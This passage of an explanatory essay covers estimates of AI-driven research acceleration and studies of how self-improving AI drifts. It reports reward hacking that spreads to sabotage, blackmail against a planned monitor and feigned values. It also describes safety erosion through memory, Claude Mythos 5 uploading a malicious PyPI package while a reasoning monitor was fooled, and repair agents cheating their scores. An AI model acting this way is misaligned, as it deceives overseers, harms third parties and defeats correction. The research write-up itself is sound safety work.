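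METR had criticised an Anthropic survey before, in its May review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, but did not agree that the survey showed this.

Reported gains also depend on whether the question is about value or speed. In METR's (2026) survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but a median gain of three times in speed. The two differ when someone quickly produces work of little value, such as a chart that nobody needs. Outsiders also tend to give lower figures for Anthropic than the company does. The online discussion *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* gives a sceptical, low-confidence estimate of about 1.55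 times for the effect on labour, whereas the company seemed to be claiming a fourfold gain.

Even a real 12-fold gain in labour could be consistent with a doubling of progress. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for labour and a fixed amount of computing, 12 times as much labour raises total research input by a factor of 12^0.33, or about 2.3. A sixfold gain would raise it by a factor of about 1.8, and a fourfold gain by about 1.6. METR's estimate of the acceleration is too uncertain to identify which of these gains is right.

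### A late arrival of reasoning models

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), proposes a different cause for the bend. The industry's best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when companies started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. This speed-up came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not change then, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may have sped up because the same advance in training reached it a year later.

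This objection challenges METR's argument by elimination. METR thought that a single breakthrough could not explain such a lasting change. But OpenAI's progress stayed on its steeper trend after 2024, when nobody credited coding agents with the speed-up. A new training method can apparently speed up progress for a long time, perhaps because it makes many further improvements possible.

Naam likewise thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change, but who leave open how much AI contributed. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are added, which fits the catching-up explanation but does not prove it.

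METR's account allows for some of this, since it gives other causes a large role in late 2025. Its researchers also saw detailed records of reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which nostalgebraist did not. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should rise again as the assistants improve, and other companies with equally good assistants should speed up too. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its pace should instead settle near its present level or fall back towards that of the industry.

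### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold at which its AI would speed up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to protect its models better against theft and monitor its AI development more closely by the time it reaches that point. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. In September it still found no sustained doubling, and in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

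METR's finding of a doubling, published about six weeks later, conflicts with this less than it seems to. METR included newer models, some of which finished training in September or October. The word "sustained" also sets a higher bar than a best estimate for one month. Because METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, careful analysts with similar scores could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold of 2.

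The threshold concerns acceleration produced by AI. By METR's central estimates, overall progress doubled, but AI multiplied it by only about 1.7. Ajeya Cotra of METR still thinks, from her reading of the assessment, that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

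McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood relative to the threshold.

### What the companies count

Companies also publish measures of how much work AI does. These figures have risen much faster than the estimated pace of progress, largely because they measure activity rather than results.

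Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared program after any review) in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

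METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, assuming that a line of code is as useful as before. All of them imply that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. A simple model shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose research output is proportional to code^w, where w is the importance of code relative to the rest of the work, and the rest stays the same. With w = 0.5, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new code is padding, output only doubles. If, in addition, w is only 0.25, output rises to 1.4 times its earlier level.

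Anthropic's second measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work counted in this figure. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be inflated if those models overrate what Claude did. Switching to a newer rating model could also change the trend.

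In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its milestone of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. An assistant that needs help can still save time, but each intervention takes some of a researcher's attention.

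None of these measures shows how much faster the next model arrives. AI could write all of the code without speeding up progress if writing code was never the bottleneck in the research. The measures do make METR's attribution more plausible, since AI could hardly have caused a large acceleration in 2026 if researchers were barely using it.

### Agents working alone

Independent tests suggest that AI agents are much better at the engineering involved in research than at producing research that experts accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran two "shadow evaluations", in which agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended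 similarly.

The result comes from only two papers, and the judges were assessing attempts at their own research questions. It still fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The staff also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. AI can therefore fail at a whole research project and still speed up research a lot, as long as people choose the questions and notice when a result is worthless.

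Naam's objection concerns the length of the tasks that AI can do reliably. OpenAI published monthly data on how often its agents succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths. In September, Naam saw no real progress in the data. After OpenAI extended and revised it in November, he concluded that the length of tasks agents could do reliably had grown from June to October, but far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. He estimates that length, at an 80% success rate, to be about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

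His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the remaining gap exists because METR times programmers with general skills, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of a factor of three or four.

The slow growth in task length may be partly misleading, because researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. If they give a better model harder tasks of the same length, its success rate can stay flat while it becomes more useful. An unreliable agent can also help if its work is quick to check, since a researcher can start ten attempts and keep one. Naam's evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that AI systems can already do hours of real research reliably on their own, but less against the claim that they speed up researchers who supervise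 them.

The dispute is partly about whether benchmarks still measure the right thing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### A doubling without a runaway

Feedback can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain further acceleration. Suppose that growth in staff and computing power would by itself improve AI at a rate g₀. Each 1% of improvement also makes research more productive, which leads to a further s% of improvement. If s stays constant and is below 1, the total rate g settles where

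g = g₀ + s·g, so g = g₀/(1 − s)

The pace eventually doubles if s = 0.5 and rises fivefold if s = 0.8. It levels off unless s reaches 1. If AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace by 1.7 and the full effect has already appeared, s is about 0.4. The rough loop strength of 0.56 calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' figures would eventually multiply the pace by 2.3.

This calculation cannot rule out a stronger loop, because a pace that keeps rising also passes through a doubling. To tell whether the pace will keep rising, researchers would need to see whether it levels off while staff and computing power grow steadily. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and it believes there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But it is not confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times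 as Anthropic supplied more detail. The scores cover only about a year since the bend, which is long enough to show that Anthropic's pace has probably increased but too short to show whether it is still increasing.

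## What sets the direction of improvement

The same rise in a score can come from very different changes in a system. A feedback signal determines which results are rewarded, but only partly determines which abilities grow, which tendencies form alongside them, and which methods the system comes to rely on. In recent experiments, all three have changed in ways that nobody chose. Developers can correct many of these changes if they know what to look for.

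### Skills, dispositions and means

The direction of improvement can refer to a system's *skills*, *dispositions* or *means*. Its skills are the kinds of task it does well. Its dispositions are tendencies that appear across many situations, such as telling the truth or respecting limits on its authority, and researchers usually infer a system's aims from them. Its means are the methods it uses for a particular task.

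Suppose a company trains a coding agent to make failing software tests pass. Its skills might change, so that it gets better at programming and worse at translation. The means it learns might be repairing the software or writing in the answers the tests expect. If it learns to cheat on the tests, its dispositions might also change, and it might start deceiving people in other work.

Training can change how a model does a task without changing its broader disposition. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained two groups of models that both learned to cheat on coding tasks, but only one group also behaved worse in situations unrelated to coding.

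### How a score selects changes

Gong and colleagues compare this cycle of proposal and selection to evolution, because later versions inherit whatever changes the system keeps. The evaluator usually works from a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for what the designers want. If two changes raise the proxy equally, they are equally likely to be kept, even if only one serves the designers' purpose.

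A hypothetical coding agent repairs 50% of the faulty programs it receives, which matches its pass rate on the tests. In each round, the updater proposes two changes. One helps the agent find the cause of a fault, and the other is a shortcut that helps it guess which answer a test expects. Each raises the pass rate by 4 percentage points, but the shortcut repairs nothing. Because the scores are equal, the system picks one at random.

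After five rounds, the agent passes 70% of the tests regardless of which changes it kept, but it could actually be repairing anywhere from 50% to 70% of the programs.

With inheritance, the agent stores each change it adopts as a recipe and uses old recipes to come up with new ones. It starts with one recipe of each kind, and the chance that its next change is of a given kind equals that kind's share of the stored recipes. If the first change is a shortcut, the chance that the second is too is 2/3. After two shortcuts, the chance of a third is 3/4, and so on. The chance of five shortcuts in a row is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × ⅘ × ⅚, or 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 32 without inheritance.

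| Shortcuts among the five changes | Tests passed | Programs really repaired | Chance without inheritance | Chance with inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 3% | 17% |
| 1 | 70% | 66% | 16% | 17% |
| 2 | 70% | 62% | 31% | 17% |
| 3 | 70% | 58% | 31% | 17% |
| 4 | 70% | 54% | 16% | 17% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 3% | 17% |

Inheritance leaves the average outcome at 60% but makes extreme outcomes much more likely, because early chance events affect later choices. An analyst who followed only the test score would see the same steady progress in every row. A second set of tests that the agent had not learned to guess would help, but measuring the original score more precisely would not.

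An open environment makes the problem worse because it gives a system more ways to raise its score without doing the job. In chess, any legal win is a real win, so the proxy matches the purpose. An agent that can edit files, search the web and talk to customers has many more options, and some of them are shortcuts. If the example had three shortcuts for every real repair method, the expected real gain after five rounds would fall from 10 points to 5, while the test score would still rise by 20.

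Shortcuts can also score higher than honest work because they are easier, in which case selection favours them systematically. Gong and colleagues propose a way to measure this:

Δ = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the risk that candidate change k carries, qₖ is its weight among the proposals, and pₖ is its weight after selection. In their example, two equally weighted proposals lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time, an average of 20%. A system that always selects the second has a shift of +10 percentage points. In the coding example the average shift is zero, so a persistently positive shift would suggest more than bad luck. Developers can calculate the shift only if they also keep and test the rejected candidates, which takes extra work.

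Outsiders may also supply the feedback. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot whose replies drew on its conversations with people on Twitter. It began posting inflammatory messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, blaming an attack by trolls. Microsoft had designed how Tay responded to users but had little control over what they said.

### Which skills grow under an open goal

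*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a stated goal determines which skills improve. In each run, an AI agent could retrain its own model and rewrite its own harness over ten rounds of up to three hours each. The agent began with Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, and a harness that offered little more than a command line. A separate controller, which the agent could not edit, ran the training and stored the versions. The controller accepted any new version that worked, whether or not it was better, and that version then ran the next round.

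The experiment had three settings. In *Open-General*, the agent chose what to improve. In *Capability-Directed*, the instructions named reasoning, knowledge or agentic work (carrying out tasks with tools) as a broad goal. Neither setting named a benchmark or returned benchmark scores, so the agent had to invent its own tests. In *Benchmark-Guided*, the instructions named one benchmark and the agent could ask for its score. All the instructions also told the agent to preserve its other abilities.

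Qu and colleagues tested the agents on 198 difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2026), 89 practical command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and 500 short factual questions (from SimpleQA). The table shows the final scores of the agents that improved themselves without benchmark feedback.

| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
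|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Chosen by the agent | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Agentic work | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Each broad goal led to a gain on at least one matching benchmark, but every run also scored lower on at least one other benchmark, despite the instruction to preserve other abilities. These side effects were hard to foresee. The agent told to improve its reasoning did not improve in mathematics, while the agent told to improve tool use gained 17 points in mathematics and the one told to improve knowledge gained 13. The knowledge run also lost 12 points on the science questions.

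Some of these changes are too small to mean much. The open run's gain in mathematics was equivalent to one problem, which is worth 3.3 points, and the agentic run's gain on Terminal-Bench came from two extra tasks. Qu and colleagues also report only one run for each goal. The loss on the science questions, at about 24 out of 198, is harder to attribute to chance.

More precise feedback did not always help. When given a named benchmark and access to its score, the agent reached 60.0% on AIME and 18.0% on Terminal-Bench, both higher than under the matching broad goals. On SimpleQA, with the same kind of access, it fell to 65.6%, more than 16 points below its starting score.

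Qu and colleagues repeated the runs with two stronger, fixed outside systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, making the changes. All eight of these systems' runs without benchmark feedback also lowered at least one score, and both systems made the agent worse at Terminal-Bench when told to improve its agentic work. The self-improving agents worked for 25 to 29 hours per run, whereas Sol stopped after little more than an hour and Astra after four to seven, so the comparison is uneven. More effort might have prevented some of the losses.

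The knowledge run shows the clearest sequence of gains. A change to the harness raised SimpleQA accuracy from 82% to 85%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its model on them, which raised accuracy to 88%. Qu and colleagues describe this as sustained recursive improvement. However, they did not run a control in which the original agent made the second change, so the result does not show that the first update made the agent better at improving itself.

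### How safe behaviour erodes

RSI-Env measured skills, whereas *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked at safety as agents changed their model weights, memory, tools or workflow (how the steps in their work are arranged). It found unsafe behaviour in all four cases, although the evidence that improvement caused it varies in strength.

The clearest before-and-after results come from two coding agents. One kept notes on strategies from three rounds of software repair, and the other optimised its workflow over 20 rounds. The researchers then asked both for harmful code. They also tried a simple fix, adding a reminder to the instructions that told the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

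| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow looked safe. It produced three answers to each request and combined them, but the combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer. Detail is usually a sign of good code, so the step was selecting on a proxy for quality within a single task. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful.

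The memory result is hard to interpret. The agent may have learned from the notes to put finishing the job above everything else. Or the notes, as a long passage of ordinary coding advice in the prompt, may have made a harmful request look routine. A control with equally long notes from an unrelated activity would help separate these explanations.

An agent can also learn from its memory to seek good ratings instead of serving its users. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a certain kind of action had earned good feedback. They then gave seven leading models these histories, each with a new case in which that action would be wrong. In one, a medical agent that had learned to reassure patients told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. The models followed the misleading pattern in most cases, and never behaved unsafely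 without the memory. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary experience would have this effect.

In a more natural simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored its own experiences. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. In between, it had refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The check used only ten test questions every ten rounds, so the exact timing is uncertain. Even so, the result shows that a long stable period may be poor evidence of future stability.

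Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Two models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them became less safe over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. On average, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of test cases when they built a tool for one task and then reused it in a riskier one. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, even the best model refused to adopt it only 7% of the time. A model that cannot recognise bad code would fail this test even before any self-improvement. When told directly to assess safety, the same model refused 69% of the time, so the way the researchers had set the task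 caused much of the weakness.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar erosion in artificial test settings. Agents that at first followed their developers' rules abandoned them after being repeatedly rewarded for breaking them, and in groups they copied successful rule-breakers. The reinforcement-learning methods developers use to instil such rules gave limited protection.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

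*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task. As Jose and Stastny describe the study, models that learned to cheat in coding exercises went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' values. Researchers call such behaviour *misaligned* because it conflicts with what the developers intended.

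Jose and Stastny repeated the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct programs would fail. The model could earn a reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers, and the instructions hinted at both tricks. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

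The researchers then tested the models for misalignment. An automated auditor put them through varied scenarios, and a second model graded them on eight kinds of bad behaviour. In one further test, a model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could invent evidence against a colleague to gain more influence. Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, but did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat.

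Instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this exercise largely prevented the spread. The models still learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had not. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to do something it associates with bad behaviour also picks up other bad behaviour, and that permission weakens the association. The remedy may not always work. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

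Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. When they checked its opinions, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after the same reinforcement learning, these models were more misaligned than those trained without the documents. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five, a gap that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.008). The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour.

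The experiment tested only one model in an artificial exercise that told it how to cheat, with another AI system as the judge, so we cannot infer from the scores how a commercial product would behave. But it shows that a model's stated views can be a poor predictor of what it will learn in its next round of training. When the documents instead linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model did not already connect with it, training moved the model in the predicted direction. Steering a model seems easier when there is no earlier association to overcome.

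### What later versions inherit

These experiments mostly follow one system over a short period. Gong and colleagues bring together evidence on longer chains of updates and describe six overlapping problems. An agent's priorities can shift, mistakes can build on earlier mistakes, false or planted information can enter memory, and safety limits can weaken. The evaluator can also become biased or change, and successors can inherit any of these faults.

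A successor may inherit a tendency that reading its training data would not reveal. Gong and colleagues cite work on "subliminal learning", in which one model's traits reach another through training data that does not visibly express them. Deleting the original source of a fault may not remove its effects, because skills or models derived from that source can still carry them.

In their survey, Gong and colleagues caution that a single training experiment that makes a model less safe does not show drift over repeated updates, and that similar faults in several successors could come from a shared influence. They recommend comparing an evolving system with an initially identical copy that cannot make a certain kind of update. Researchers can also plant a fault, let the system adapt, then remove its source and see whether the effect remains. Few experiments on drift meet this standard, so there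 is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

### How much developers can steer

Developers choose much of the feedback, and their choices have large effects, so the direction of improvement is not entirely unknown. One sentence about whether cheating was acceptable changed how Llama behaved in unrelated situations, and the instruction to improve knowledge raised factual accuracy in RSI-Env. But developers cannot yet reliably predict the side effects of their choices. The artificial documents had the opposite effect to the one intended, and direct feedback on SimpleQA was followed by a large drop.

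Developers can also limit the changes they accept. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a system that tracks shifts in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of a model's output as it improves itself, and enforces stated constraints. On three types of benchmark task, quality rose while the measures of alignment stayed stable. Drift can therefore be avoided, at least where developers can write down what must stay the same. The system records only whether each constraint is met or broken, and *SAHOO* leaves open whether a model could learn to evade the drift detector.

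Checks between versions are another safeguard, but they mainly find problems their designers thought to test for. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. The model's output repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, but the means were reckless.

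Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. In a simulation of the incident that it built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Developers can therefore use tests to track a known fault, although the newer models may behave differently outside a simulation. Anthropic found no single cause in its training. It also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

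Even good checks give weaker assurance as updates accumulate. Suppose each update independently has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault after 50 updates is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real updates are not independent, and some faults later disappear, but a process that produces new versions faster still needs better tests to stay equally safe.

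### Automated repair

The most encouraging evidence comes from using AI agents to correct faults in other AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults in a small model. The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking and leaking private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result with the others.

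The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. Closing 80% of one gap and 20% of another counts as 40%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

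According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so the variety of measures mattered.

The agents' best methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. But the conditions favored the agents, whose winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The comparison is better evidence that agents can easily search through many methods than that they have better ideas.

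A second experiment is closer to recursive development. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. However, these scores came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 had optimised for. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten faults and does not apply directly to alignment as a whole. They did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Jose and Stastny's documents did not survive.

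The repairing agents were also working towards a score, and some tried to cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier result. In others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer or built training data that imitated the benchmarks. None of these 39 attempts became a winning method, but the monitor was another copy of the model that powered the agents, and the count includes only the cheating it detected.

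The hardest problems may also be the ones without a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results people cannot easily judge. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work that shares the same hidden error, even if none of them intended harm, and developers would trust a faulty successor. Chen and colleagues do not refute this, because they chose faults that existing tests could measure. Their agents also tended to settle on similar solutions. When the fault was flattery, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, so a weakness in that approach would have affected nearly all of them.

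## Whether the uncertainty can be removed

AI companies could remove some of the uncertainty about self-improving systems by publishing figures they already hold. Some of the uncertainty may be permanent, because nobody can forecast in detail what a system will discover if its discoveries are new to everyone. Forecasts of how fast the system will improve can still succeed, as long as the process behind the improvement stays much the same.

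### Four kinds of uncertainty

The easiest uncertainty to remove is about quantities that nobody has measured. For example, a company could probably work out the generation time of its improvement loops from its project records. Several of the bottlenecks that might slow automated research also haven't been measured, though they could be.

People who agree on every measurement can also disagree about which equation fits the measurements. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the standard growth equation, a rising growth rate means the measure will reach a vertical asymptote. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year and would still be finite on every date.

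In some processes, small differences grow. Ord describes feedback loops as "exquisitely sensitive" near the borderline between one kind of growth and another, and measurements of intelligence are rough. The system in the earlier example starts at a rate that would triple its efficiency in a year. With an exponent p of 1.2, the asymptote was about 4.6 years away. It would be 9.1 years away if p were 1.1 and 91 years away if p were 1.01, and there would be no asymptote if p were 1. An estimate of 1.05, give or take 0.05, is therefore consistent with an asymptote at any time from about nine years onward, or with none at all.

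Errors in measuring today's capability can grow too. In Burtsev's model, such an error would behave like a small lead. If it grew 2.25-fold a year, the maximum in the earlier example, a measurement ten times as precise would extend a forecast by only 2.8 years.

No measurement of today's system could remove the remaining kind of uncertainty, even in principle. For self-improving systems, the two main candidates for this kind of uncertainty are the content of future discoveries and the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

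### Discoveries that nobody can describe yet

The strongest argument for a limit of principle has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a self-improving system becomes depends on what it discovers.
2. Some of its discoveries will be things that nobody knows now.
3. To predict a discovery in full detail is already to make it.
4. Therefore nobody can predict the system's path in full detail.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in this way about human history in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to derive society's future from laws of history. Naimisha Forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the main steps of his argument: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and we cannot predict that growth by scientific methods, so we cannot predict the course of history.

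The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the first premise well, since its later versions inherited the editing methods that earlier ones had worked out.

The second premise is a claim about the world, and it could be false. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* accuses Popper of trying to prove it by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know answers they don't know. The critic still thinks unforeseen discoveries are likely, because there have been many in the past.

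How safe that bet is depends on the learning system's environment. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work about AI, notes that a very simple and closed domain may leave nothing to discover. For example, perfect play at noughts and crosses is already known, so no machine can surprise an expert by playing it better. No one has a complete list of the best moves in an open environment, so the second premise is much safer there.

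The third premise depends on the words "in full detail". If someone in 1957 could have described exactly how the internet would work, they would already have had that knowledge. But some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. Similarly, an AI researcher can expect next year's training methods to need a third of the computing power that today's methods need, without knowing what the new methods will be.

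Popper wrote that his argument applied only as far as new knowledge influences events, and that it left room for predicting what will happen under stated conditions, as economists do. So although we can't know everything important about a self-improving system's future, we may know some of it.

Popper did not regard his short argument as a proof. He published a formal one in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he aimed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded from this that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

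If Popper is right, a self-improving system cannot remove the uncertainty by becoming a better forecaster, because it would need to forecast its own discoveries. A separate, faster computer might run a copy of the system and produce the results sooner. But then the copy would have made the discoveries, and in an open environment the computer would also need a copy of the surroundings. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes a similar difficulty for an AI that designs its successor, since the AI must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

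### Predicting the result without the moves

The principle takes its name from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what would happen after machines became more intelligent than people.

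Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Deep Blue played better than its programmers did, so they could not always predict its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines Kasparov playing against an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is the higher probability he gives to Kasparov winning. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where he can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

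Knowing the probability of every move would still not be enough to predict who will win. Arbital describes a player called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer then has the same expectations about each player's moves but very different expectations about who will win. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the observer had missed, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

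So a forecast of the outcome has to draw on something besides the individual moves. In Yudkowsky's airport example, he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and is competent enough to get him there. A self-improving system's aims and competence are both uncertain, because its aims may drift as it changes and its competence is what we are trying to forecast.

The most predictable result is a rise in the score used to select changes. The hypothetical coding agent in the previous section always ended with the same pass rate, no matter how few programs it actually repaired. Being confident that a system will reach its target doesn't help us predict what we care about if the target is a poor proxy for it.

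Some predictions need less knowledge of the goal. Money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so Arbital suggests that we may sometimes be surer of a capable agent's strategies than of its aims. Known limits also let us be confident that a system won't turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry, however intelligent it becomes.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another limit comes from computer science. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Such properties include printing the number 7 at some point and never sending a password to a stranger.

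The proof builds on an earlier result that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a checker that could always determine whether a program prints 7. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when P stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether P stops, which the earlier result rules out. A similar construction works for other properties of behaviour.

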